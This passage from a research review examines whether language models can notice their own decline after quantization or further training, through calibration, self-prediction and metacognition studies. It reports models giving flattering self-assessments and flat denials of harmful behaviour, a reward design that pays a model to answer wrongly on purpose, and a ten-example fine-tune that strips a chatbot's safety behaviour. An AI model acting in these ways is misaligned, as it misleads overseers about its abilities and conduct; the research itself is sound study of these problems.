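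The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was more flattering answers. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description put their own rate 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general. When models saw the exact questions, the gap was 9 points. On the exam, they predicted higher scores for themselves than for agents in general.

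A constant bias of this kind wouldn't hide a decline from someone who asked the same model before and after a modification, but a flat denial would. In a follow-up with six of the models, 72% of answers to the first-person question were flat denials (exactly zero), compared with 49% when the question was about AI in general.

### Why the exam reveals little about self-knowledge

The exam is the only one of the nine evaluations that measures ability, and it is badly suited to finding self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in each evaluation was specific to a model:

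individual share = 1 − (r ÷ c)²

Here r is the correlation between one model's results and the average of the other models' results, and c is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given sampling noise. On the exam, the individual share was about 0.04, so r was about 98% of c. The same subjects were hard for all the models. The share was about 0.97 for rule-breaking by the airline agent.

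Because almost nothing about a model's exam results was specific to that model, one with perfect knowledge of its own strengths would have predicted those results only slightly better than one that knew only which subjects AI systems find difficult. The lack of an advantage for first-person questions on the exam is therefore not evidence that models have no knowledge of their own abilities.

Damage could change this. If quantization ruined one model's performance in law but not in physics, its results would no longer match other models', and a forecast based on its current state could be more accurate than a general one. The researchers did not run the exam on damaged models. Even if they had, the correlation would have revealed only uneven damage, because a model that lost 20 points in every subject and kept making the same predictions would have the same correlation as before.

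### Separating "I know this" from "this is easy"

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to estimate the probability that they could answer a question, before seeing any proposed answer. The estimate came from a small extra output added to the model. To train it, they had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, they trained it on 20 copies of the question labelled as known and 10 labelled as unknown. On new trivia questions, their largest model separated questions it could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.86. Trained only on trivia, it reached 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.61 on completing stories.

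They pointed out that such a model might only be learning how hard questions are in general. To check, they compared the estimates of two models, A and B, which had the same size and design but had learned from different text. They used 650 trivia questions that only A answered correctly and 826 that only B did. Model A gave an average estimate of 0.46 on the questions only it got right and 0.41 on the others, while model B gave 0.48 and 0.41. General difficulty can't make both models more confident on their own questions, so the estimates contained some information specific to each model, but the effect was small, an average of about 6 percentage points.

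Later studies differ on whether a model has any advantage in judging itself. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict which exam questions Llama3-70B would answer correctly. Llama3-70B's predictions were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B's were right 78.2% of the time. A record of past results did help. A small model trained on the results of eight models predicted each of them better than versions trained on that model's results alone. But such a record describes each model as it was when it was tested, so a later modification would make the record out of date.

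Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that comparisons like this one can hide self-knowledge. Any two of the three models they studied were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. An outside model can therefore predict another model's success fairly well from signs of its own success.

Researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. They compared probes that read the model's own activations with probes that read another model's, using only questions where the two models' results differed. Probes that read the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but none in maths. One explanation is that recalling a fact leaves a trace specific to the model, whereas the difficulty of a maths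 problem is visible in the problem itself. If so, a model might detect a loss of factual knowledge more easily than a loss of mathematical ability.

This kind of information may never reach what the model says. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) collected yes-or-no confidence judgements from 20 frontier models on six benchmarks. The relationship between confidence and performance collapsed once the researchers removed questions on which all the models agreed. Some information seems to get lost at the final step. On half of the benchmarks, a simple statistical model using surface features of the written reasoning did better than the median model's own repeated judgements.

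Even a real advantage in self-prediction might not help a damaged model detect the damage. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute about models fine-tuned to predict behaviour. One group found that such models predict themselves better than other models predict them. Another group replied that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and that each model most resembles itself. A lightly quantized model still closely resembles the original, so an advantage that came only from resemblance would do little to help it tell the two apart.

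### Tests that avoid self-report

A model can convincingly describe its own uncertainty by imitating descriptions in its training text. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) therefore adapts methods from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can decline a difficult trial.

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to an imaginary teammate, aiming for the highest team score. It has already seen how well the teammate did on similar questions. A model that can use its own uncertainty should delegate the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman tested 17 models on multiple-choice and short-answer questions about science and general facts. He computed how strongly the models' decisions correlated with their earlier results, after allowing for signs of difficulty such as a question's topic, length and human difficulty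 rating.

Many models did better than chance, but the highest correlation between a model's decisions to pass on questions and its correctness was 0.3. The highest correlation with how evenly a model had spread its probability over the answer options was nearly 0.5. Visible signs of a question's difficulty often predicted the decisions at least as well, and some models misread these signs. Several passed on more of the questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

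The controls in this experiment cover features of the question and its difficulty for people, but not how other AI models did on it. A model could therefore have correctly passed on some questions by predicting which ones AI systems in general tend to get wrong.

Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, is harder to pass with general knowledge. He shows the model a question it has answered before, without its old answer, and tells it that the answer was wrong. To avoid repeating the answer, the model has to work out what it would have said. He compared how often models changed their answers with how often they did so when told only that the answer had been lost in transmission. The best models made about half of the changes they should have. For GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, none of the other explanations he tested, such as picking at random, accounted for the results on both sets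 of questions.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) provides more direct evidence that models use their current state. The researchers altered models' activations to strengthen or weaken their internal confidence signal. Models declined fewer questions when the signal was stronger and more when it was weaker. If models relied only on general knowledge of how hard questions are, changing the signal would not have this effect. But because the researchers changed the signal directly, the result does not show that losing an ability would weaken it. The signal might stay just as strong while the model's answers get worse.

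### Predicting success on longer tasks

Models are poor at estimating whether they can finish a task. Barkan and colleagues tested models on 1,140 programming tasks. All of the models were overconfident, but most gave higher probabilities of success to tasks they could do than to tasks they couldn't. Newer and larger models weren't generally better at telling the two apart, though successive Claude models did improve. The researchers did not check whether a model's forecasts matched its own results better than they matched other models' results, so the forecasts may also reflect how hard the tasks are for models in general.

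Another experiment tested whether experience helps models judge their abilities. In 512 trials, each model could accept or decline nine programming contracts in turn, earning $1 for a success and losing $1 for a failure. The model had a 50% chance of being able to do each one. Earlier contracts and their outcomes stayed in the context. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1's behavior barely changed, and it made roughly no profit.

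A damaged model might learn from this kind of evidence that it had become worse, but the models made limited use of it. All of them still predicted success more than half the time after repeated failures. The models that earned more did so mainly by turning down more work, and they got little better at judging which tasks they could do.

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software-repair tasks and asked for a new estimate after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also found more overconfidence than underconfidence among newer models on 100 harder tasks. Of the estimates for failed tasks, 62% were at least 0.7, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 0.3. Before starting work, Gemini 3 Pro gave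 an average estimate of 99%.

### Forecasts before and after a change

Kadavath and colleagues tested how a model's estimates of its own knowledge change with the text it is given. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model estimated an 18% chance that it knew the answer. With a relevant Wikipedia article placed before the question, the estimate rose to 78%. On maths problems, irrelevant hints lowered the estimates, but misleading hints partly fooled the model. So an estimate can respond to the current context without special training. However, neither Kadavath's group, nor Ackerman, nor Barkan and colleagues removed an ability from a model and then measured its self-assessment again.

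Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a maths problem. After the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini did so in all ten. When the researchers showed each model both versions of the problem and asked whether the addition would change its answer, both models said no.

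Across 18 models and several kinds of question, models' predictions of their own behaviour were better than a fixed guess but far from perfect. Further training improved the predictions. But a trained Qwen model could predict a Llama model's behaviour better than the trained Llama could, so much of the improvement may have come from getting better at prediction in general.

Blandfort and Pawar tried to give four models self-knowledge by fine-tuning them on records of their own answers. Each model was shown a few yes-or-no questions of one kind and trained to predict how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with yes, with the measured count as the target. The researchers then tested the models on new kinds of question and measured how much more often each model endorsed a behaviour when that meant answering yes than when it meant answering no.

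All four models became better at predicting this gap, but the training also changed the gap, by an average of 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B and 4 in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour, so they partly described the model as it was before training. The other three models' predictions fitted their new behaviour at least as well as the old. None of this training consistently improved predictions of exam results.

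They also trained models to predict features of a single response, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy at this rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation for its descriptions of its general behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They hypothesize that while reading a prompt, a model computes much of what it needs to predict its response, but that nothing in this computation represents its success rate across many situations. If they are right, asking a damaged model whether it can solve a particular multiplication is more likely to reveal the damage than asking how good it is at arithmetic.

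## Confidence after quantization

Quantization lets researchers make the before-and-after comparison that most studies of self-knowledge lack. They can ask a model the same questions at 16 bits and at 4 bits and see whether its confidence drops along with its accuracy. Average confidence often falls less than accuracy, and in one badly damaged model confidence rose. Nearly all of these results are for token probabilities, and researchers have rarely measured the confidence that quantized models state in words or numbers.

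### How rounding errors reach the probabilities

To choose between answers, a model computes a score for each one and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of an answer = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all the answers

Rounding a model's weights slightly raises or lowers the score of each possible answer, but only the differences between scores matter. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows when this changes the model's answer. If the errors favour the runner-up by more than the margin, which is the gap between the top two scores, the two answers swap places. If every score moves by less than half the margin, the top answer stays the same.

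Suppose a question has two possible answers, and rounding lowers the leading score by 0.5 and raises the other by 0.5:

| Margin before | Confidence before | Result of rounding | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.88 | Same answer, margin 1.0 | 0.73 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | Other answer, margin 0.6 | 0.65 |

In the second row, the model switches answers and is more confident in the new answer than it was in the old one. If the old answer was right, the model is now wrong and more confident than before.

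Rounding errors don't depend on which answer is right, but they can still affect right and wrong answers differently. This is probably because a right answer usually gets its high score from many weights that training tuned to the evidence in the question. Errors in those weights make the model worse at using that evidence, so the right answer's lead tends to shrink. A wrong answer may lead for another reason, such as a familiar phrase, whose effect the errors don't necessarily weaken.

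Damage can also make a model confident for reasons unrelated to the question. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to the small model Qwen3-0.6B at several precisions, with the options in different orders. One question asked what would be most useful at home during a power failure. The 16-bit model chose flashlights and batteries in all four orders shown, while the 4-bit version chose whatever was listed as option A.

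From 8 bits to 3 bits, the model's accuracy fell from 49% to 25%, which is no better than guessing, but its average confidence rose from 0.67 to 0.77. The AUROC of its confidence fell from 0.68 to 0.50, so its confidence no longer helped separate right answers from wrong ones. This is an extreme case, because the researchers used the simplest form of rounding on a very small model.

### Average confidence and average accuracy

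Proskurina and colleagues made the first systematic measurements in 2024. They reduced models from four families to 4 bits with GPTQ, a method that uses sample text to choose the rounded weights, and tested them on six sets of common-sense questions. Mistral-7B lost 0.3 to 1.5 points of accuracy and LLaMA-7B lost 2.0 to 4.3. For both models, calibration error rose on four of the six tests and fell on the other two. The largest change in calibration error for either model was a 7.7-point drop, for LLaMA-7B on yes-or-no questions about a text.

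The researchers looked at confidence in more detail on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. Four models with about 7 billion weights each lost 0.7 to 3.2 points of accuracy when quantized. Their average confidence, which was over 96% before quantization, changed by at most 0.3 points. Their confidence in wrong answers stayed at about 95%.

The paper's main finding is that quantization lowers confidence in the right answer, meaning the probability a model gives to the right option, whether or not it picks that option. On HellaSwag, this confidence fell by 0.6 to 3.1 points. But these models put nearly all their probability on a single option, so their confidence in the right answer is almost the same as their accuracy. For LLaMA-7B before quantization, confidence was 56.8% and accuracy was 56.9%. The fall in confidence therefore mostly reflects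 the loss of accuracy, and a user can't observe it without already knowing the right answers.

The researchers also found that probabilities shifted most on questions where the original model had low confidence. This fits the argument about margins, since low-confidence answers have small margins.

Later studies found more variation. Singh and Sajjad tested Phi-2, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and two Qwen2.5 models at 8 and 4 bits on five datasets. Most accuracy losses were small, and the 4-bit versions were usually slightly less confident than the originals. Calibration error stayed the same or rose in the Qwen models, tended to fall in Mistral, and fell consistently in Llama-2-7B at 8 bits but not at 4 bits.

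Yang and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with eight models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights and nine benchmarks. Across ten ways of producing a 4-bit model, accuracy fell in 76–85% of the combinations of model and benchmark, and calibration error rose in 58–74%. On six of the benchmarks, they also reported confidence separately for right and wrong answers, from which one can work out approximate averages:

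| Test | Change in precision | Change in accuracy | Change in average confidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B on HellaSwag | 16 to 4 bits | −3.2 points | −0.3 points | Proskurina and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B on HellaSwag | 16 to 4 bits | −1.5 points | None | Proskurina and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B on recognising toxic comments | 16 to 4 bits | −14% | −13% | Singh and Sajjad |
| Eight models on six benchmarks, NF4 method | 16 to 4 bits | −2.9 points | About −0.8 points | Yang and colleagues |
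| The same models and benchmarks, GPTQ with sample questions | 16 to 4 bits | −3.5 points | About −3.7 points | Yang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-0.6B on four benchmarks | 8 to 3 bits | −23 points | +10 points | Khan and colleagues |

In two of these rows, confidence fell about as far as accuracy. Yang and colleagues' two rows suggest that such a match does not show that models detected their own decline. The models and questions were the same and the losses of accuracy were similar, yet confidence fell more than four times as far with one quantization method as with the other. If the drop in confidence reflected the loss of accuracy, it should not depend so much on how the rounding was done.

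Singh and Sajjad's results suggest the same thing. Llama-2-7B became 11% less confident on a test of physical common sense, although they do not report a substantial loss of accuracy on it. They also do not list the 8-bit Phi-2, which lost 17% on judging film reviews, among the notable drops in confidence.

The probabilities can also change a great deal while accuracy stays almost the same. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) quantized Teuken-7B to 4 bits and found that its accuracy on one test went from 68.9% to 68.7%, while 56% of the total next-token probability moved from some tokens to others. They compared probabilities for every token the model could produce, so much of this shift may have been between tokens that were not possible answers. Someone with both versions could tell from this shift that the model had changed, but not that it had become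 worse.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Quantization might leave a model's average confidence too high but still higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Across Yang and colleagues' six benchmarks, average confidence in right and wrong answers was 84.2% and 70.7% for the original models, 83.5% and 71.0% with NF4, and 80.6% and 68.2% with GPTQ and sample questions. The gap shrank by only about 1 percentage point with either method.

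Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, found a much larger effect in Qwen2-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. The model identified the food in 100 photographs, which Ferdous also blurred, darkened or otherwise degraded to create 19 conditions. Quantization to 4 bits reduced accuracy only from 90.4% to 88.8%, but the AUROC of the model's token probabilities fell from 0.95 to 0.80, making its confidence a worse guide to which answers to check. The size of the effect is uncertain because each condition had only about ten wrong answers to compare with the right ones.

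Because AUROC tends to fall along with accuracy, some researchers use the M-ratio instead. It builds on d′, the signal-detection measure. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's actual match between confidence and correctness. The M-ratio divides this by the model's real d′ on the task:

M-ratio = meta-d′ ÷ d′

If d′ is 1.0 and meta-d′ is 0.6, the M-ratio is 0.6, so the model's confidence reflects only part of the information behind its answers.

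Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, used the M-ratio to look for subjects in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct was poor at judging its answers. In a version with about 5 bits per weight, science appeared to be one. Cacioli then trained LoRA adapters to raise the model's confidence in its right science answers and tested the result at 16 bits. The gap in confidence between right and wrong science answers doubled, but meta-d′ did not improve.

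To find out why, Cacioli gave the untrained model the same 3,000 trivia questions at both precisions, using the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as its confidence:

| Subject | M-ratio, 5 bits | M-ratio, 16 bits | AUROC, 5 bits | AUROC, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1.35 (1st) | 1.44 (2nd) | 0.619 (4th) | 0.643 (4th) |
| Geography | 1.21 (2nd) | 0.80 (3rd) | 0.629 (3rd) | 0.668 (3rd) |
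| History | 0.62 (3rd) | 0.47 (4th) | 0.669 (2nd) | 0.672 (2nd) |
| Arts | 0.61 (4th) | 1.54 (1st) | 0.710 (1st) | 0.680 (1st) |

Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.00 between the two sets of M-ratios and 1.00 between the two sets of AUROCs. The ranks in the table give −0.2 for the M-ratios, but this doesn't affect the argument. Cacioli's explanation is that quantization changed d′ by different amounts in different subjects. In arts, d′ was 0.56 at 16 bits and 0.89 at 5 bits. Because the M-ratio divides by d′, the M-ratio ranking changed even though the AUROC ranking did not.

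Rank correlations over four subjects in one model are weak evidence. Four subjects can be ranked in only 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings would match exactly one time in 24. The top three AUROCs at 16 bits are also within 0.012 of each other, so a slightly different set of questions might have reordered them. The M-ratio is unstable when d′ is below 0.5, as it was for science at both precisions. It was also designed for two-choice tasks, but the questions here were open trivia questions.

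The subjects' ranking by M-ratio may change even without quantization. In Cacioli's earlier measurements at 5 bits, on different questions, science had the lowest M-ratio of the four subjects, at 0.79, but in the new comparison at 5 bits it had the highest. AUROC was slightly lower in three subjects and slightly higher in one, so the safest reading is that quantization to 5 bits had small and mixed effects on this model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

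### Stated confidence

Stated confidence could behave differently from token probability, because a model has to generate it as text. In *Quantized Can Still Be Calibrated*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both in three models at 4 bits, using two quantization methods and two question sets. For token probability, they asked the model whether an answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". For stated confidence, they showed it the answer along with some alternatives and asked how confident it was.

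They scored both with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The table gives the range of changes after quantization:

| Model | Token probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% to 24% worse | 2% to 48% worse |
| Mistral-7B | 3% better to 3% worse | 1% better to 2% worse |
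| Qwen2.5-7B | 2% to 36% worse | 1% to 7% worse |

Across both measures of error, 41 of the paper's 48 comparisons showed worse results after quantization. However, every model rated the same pool of answers, including answers from other models, so the results reflect how well a model judges a given answer. They don't show whether its confidence in its own answers fell along with its accuracy, and the paper doesn't give the original models' accuracy for comparison.

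The measurements of stated confidence are also inconsistent. In one set of results, quantization changed Qwen2.5-7B's error on the second measure by less than 2%. In another, which used the same measure and questions, its error rose by about a quarter. The second set of results covers six sizes of Qwen2.5, and the smallest model improved after quantization.

Ferdous measured stated confidence and token probability in the same answers. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 before quantization and 0.61 after, both little better than guessing. Quantization more clearly reduced how often the model gave a usable number, from 99% of the time at 16 bits to 64% at 4 bits. The quantized model often named the food but left out the confidence. The two AUROCs therefore cover different sets of answers, so the small rise may not be an improvement.

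Stated confidence may barely change when a model of this size loses capability. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion weights state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right. A model that almost always answers 95% or 100% gives about the same number before and after it is damaged. Neither Zhong and colleagues nor Ferdous report how far average stated confidence fell for a given loss of accuracy, so it is unclear whether confidence fell as much as accuracy did.

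### When calibration improves

The strongest evidence that quantization can improve calibration comes from models that match images to written labels and don't generate text. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such models with 16 quantization methods. Of 20,160 runs with 8-bit weights and activations, nearly 40% had lower calibration error, and 8.5% improved in both calibration and accuracy.

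After quantization, calibration often improved in models trained on carefully selected images and captions, while models trained on noisy web data had 49% more calibration error on average. Quantizing the part of the model that processes the labels was especially harmful. With further training during quantization, the average calibration error ended up 5% below that of the original models.

Bouguerra and colleagues suggest that rounding noise suppresses fine details and so reduces overconfidence. But they report that models trained on selected data were underconfident before quantization. An underconfident model can become better calibrated just by losing accuracy. If its confidence stays at 60% while its accuracy falls from 70% to 65%, the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 5. Better calibration after quantization is therefore not evidence that a model has detected its loss of accuracy.

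### Repairing confidence

Temperature scaling is the simplest fix. It divides all of a model's scores by one number, the temperature, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on questions with known answers. In the earlier example, rounding made the model switch to the other answer with a margin of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.65. A temperature of 2 halves the margin and lowers the confidence to 0.57. The model still gives that answer, because dividing every score by the same positive number can't change which is highest.

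Yang and colleagues found this pattern in practice. On the six benchmarks, their 4-bit models had up to 1.5 points more calibration error than the originals. After temperature scaling, the 4-bit models had about 5 points less error than the originals, although the originals had not been scaled. Scaling did not change accuracy or the share of answers that matched the original models' answers. More flexible corrections did change some answers. One raised average accuracy from 68.3% to 70.3% but lowered agreement with the original models from 82% to 78%, so it did not restore the original models' decisions.

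It may be better to protect those decisions during quantization. Yang and colleagues tested this on questions where the model has to decide whether a passage contains the answer, which matters for knowing when to decline. When GPTQ used ordinary Wikipedia text as its sample, the 4-bit models made the same decision as the originals 74% of the time. Agreement rose to 85% when three-quarters of the sample consisted of examples on which the original model was unsure.

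Zhong and colleagues tried to repair confidence with a soft prompt, a set of 256 trained vectors that a program places before the user's text. They kept the quantized weights fixed and trained the vectors on answers labelled right or wrong from the same two question sets. Error fell in 38 of 48 comparisons, but for Qwen2.5-7B one measure of token-probability error rose by 40–53%. Accuracy also changed, rising by as much as 16 points for Mistral-7B on one of the question sets and falling by about 2 points for a quantized Llama on a broader exam.

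A developer can also leave the model's confidence as it is and change the cut-off below which the system declines to answer. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports that three models lost 2.8 to 3.7 points of accuracy when quantized to 4 bits. Their error rate on the questions they answered stayed below 10% because the researchers reset the cut-off using the quantized models' own results.

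Temperature scaling, soft prompts and new cut-offs all require someone to test the quantized model on questions with known answers. That person supplies the evidence of current performance and makes the comparison, so a successful repair doesn't show that the model could have detected its own decline.

### Asking the same question again

Asking a model the same question again can provide some evidence of its errors without an answer key. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) tried to predict which answers from an 8-bit Qwen3-0.6B were wrong. The spread of the model's own probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.682. Checking whether a lower-precision copy disagreed was little better, at 0.684. Asking the 8-bit model again with the options in a different order, and comparing the two sets of probabilities, gave 0.732.

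Inconsistent answers can also reveal an overall decline. Khan and colleagues measured how often Qwen3-0.6B changed its answer when they reordered the options. At 16 bits, the model was 49% accurate and changed its answer in 42% of comparisons. Accuracy fell to 35% at 4 bits and 25% at 3 bits, while the rate of changed answers rose to 64% and then 75%. Across the five precisions tested, lower accuracy always came with more frequent changes, both in this model and in the larger Qwen3-1.7B.

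Averaging the probabilities over four orders also reduced the 4-bit model's calibration error from 33 points to 9. In these models, inconsistency tracked the loss of accuracy much better than confidence in a single answer did. Using inconsistency as a warning would require a baseline, taken before quantization, of how often the model changes its answers, and it would still miss mistakes that the model makes every time.

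## Confidence and self-description after further training

Further training deliberately changes what a model says, including how sure it sounds, whereas any effect of quantization on confidence is a side effect of saving memory. Further training can therefore remove an ability while leaving the model's confidence in that ability unchanged or raising it.

### What training rewards

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chatbot on 5,000 legal questions with expert answers. For each answer, training reduces a loss of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the expert's text. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts the loss from 0.51 to 0.11, so training keeps raising the probability even when the expert's answer is already the most likely one. The experts' answers probably also sound confident. If this training damages the chatbot's arithmetic, the legal data contains no examples of it getting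 a sum wrong and nothing else that would lower its estimate of how well it can add.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In maths and programming, developers usually give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that rewarding only correctness can encourage guessing.

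Adding a reward for calibration can give a model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. Suppose the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus w times the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. A model that has a 50% chance of being right and honestly says so scores 0.5 − 0.25w on average. If w is 3, that is −0.25, so the model would do better to give an answer it knows is wrong and state a confidence of zero, which scores 0. If w is 1, the honest attempt averages 0.25 and this incentive disappears. The same paper derives conditions under which a reward encourages both accuracy and calibration.

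### Measurements from 2026

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) followed Qwen3-8B through reinforcement learning on maths problems. Its average confidence on a set of competition questions rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The model became more accurate but also excessively confident in wrong answers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found a similar problem with stated confidence. After such training, it clusters on the same few values for right and wrong answers, even with some methods that explicitly train calibration.

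*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six models before and after post-training, meaning instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. On multiple-choice exam questions, post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points and calibration error by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in the chat format users normally see added 2.7 points of calibration error. The total increase in calibration error ranged from about 5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 36 for Gemma 3 4B. The error figures are based on the probabilities of all four options, so they aren't directly comparable with measurements of the chosen answer alone.

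The researchers also asked each model how confident it was that an answer was correct, showing the answer either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident in the same answer when it appeared to be their own, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. Presenting a model's answers as the user's therefore reduced its overconfidence.

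These models mostly gained accuracy, so the results show confidence rising faster than ability. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) comes closer to measuring confidence in abilities that training might damage. It reports models' stated confidence on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, after fine-tuning on a separate task. In one case, standard fine-tuning worsened the Brier score by 14.7 points, and a gentler method worsened it by 9.1. But a worse Brier score could mean that accuracy fell while confidence stayed the same, or that confidence rose with no change in accuracy.

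### Using the original model as a reference

Developers can use the original model to correct a post-trained model's confidence without an answer key. Suppose the original gives an answer a confidence of 0.73, and the post-trained model gives the same answer 0.95. In a two-option question, those figures correspond to logit margins of about 1 and 3, so dividing the post-trained model's logits by a temperature of 3 brings its confidence back to about 0.73. A method called DACA fits one temperature to many such questions, using only those on which the two models agree. Including the others would match the post-trained model's confidence to the original's confidence in a different answer, which tends to make the post-trained model underconfident.

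*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Dual-Align, a method that uses the disagreements too. A model computes its answer in layers, and researchers can read off provisional probabilities at each one. When the pre-trained and post-trained models agreed, these probabilities stayed close throughout, but the post-trained model ended up more confident. When they disagreed, the probabilities diverged sharply at one of the middle layers. Dual-Align also matches how steadily support for the answer builds up after that point, but it still produces a single temperature.

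| Model | Calibration error after post-training | With DACA | With Dual-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8 points | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.7 points | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.8 points | 16.8 | 5.2 |

A temperature fitted with an answer key gave errors of 1.5 and 2.3 points for the first two models, so Dual-Align comes close without needing an answer key. But a single temperature applies the same correction to every subject, so it can't show which ability a model has lost. The questions on which the two models disagree are more useful for finding losses, although the new model will have learned to answer some of them. Either way, the developer has to keep the original model and compare the new one with it.

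### Knowledge that is gone and knowledge that is out of reach

When a model stops answering questions it used to get right, the knowledge may be gone, or it may still be in the weights but no longer reach the output. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, call the second case spurious forgetting. To tell the two apart, they trained a model on facts about invented people, so that they knew exactly what it had learned and when:

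1. The model read biographies of 100,000 people, covering facts such as birthdays and employers.
2. It learned to answer questions about those people, reaching nearly 100% accuracy.
3. It then trained on 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the first group fell to about 10%.
4. The researchers took copies of the model from different points in this training, briefly retrained each on questions about half of the first group, and tested it on the other half.

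The retraining contained none of the facts in the test, so a model that had lost them should have scored close to zero. The copies scored nearly 100% during those first 150 steps, and still 96% at the end of training on the new people. Almost all of the apparent forgetting was therefore a loss of access to facts the model still stored.

The effects of safety training can disappear and return in a similar way. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 chatbot on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity, and its safety score on harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Ten examples of refusals brought the score back to about 99%.

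Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, studied what hides the old facts. They found that recall can collapse, partly recover while the model trains only on new facts, and then slowly decline for good. In a simplified model of memory, they derived how the internal representation of an old fact moves early in training:

rate of change = −α × average error signal from the new facts

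Here α measures how much structure the facts share. To a first approximation, the right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so they all shift in the same way. If the new answers are concentrated in one part of the vocabulary, this shared shift favours those answers for all the old facts.

Suppose that, when asked where someone lives, a model gives Paris a score of 5, Rome 3 and Oslo 2. It answers Paris, correctly, with a confidence of 0.84. Training on new people who all live in Scandinavia then adds 6 to Oslo's score. The model now answers Oslo, wrongly, and its confidence rises to 0.95. Paris still scores 2 points more than Rome, and subtracting the 6 points added to Oslo would restore the right answer. These numbers are invented, but Palit and colleagues found that when their simplified model's recall of old facts was at its lowest, it still ranked the correct answer above the other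 old answers for most of those facts.

Removing the shared shift eliminated the collapse in a model trained on invented biographies. In an ordinary pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts. The slow decline instead happens because small changes specific to each fact build up and gradually erase it. When the new answers were spread across the whole vocabulary, only this gradual loss appeared.

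### What a correct self-report would be

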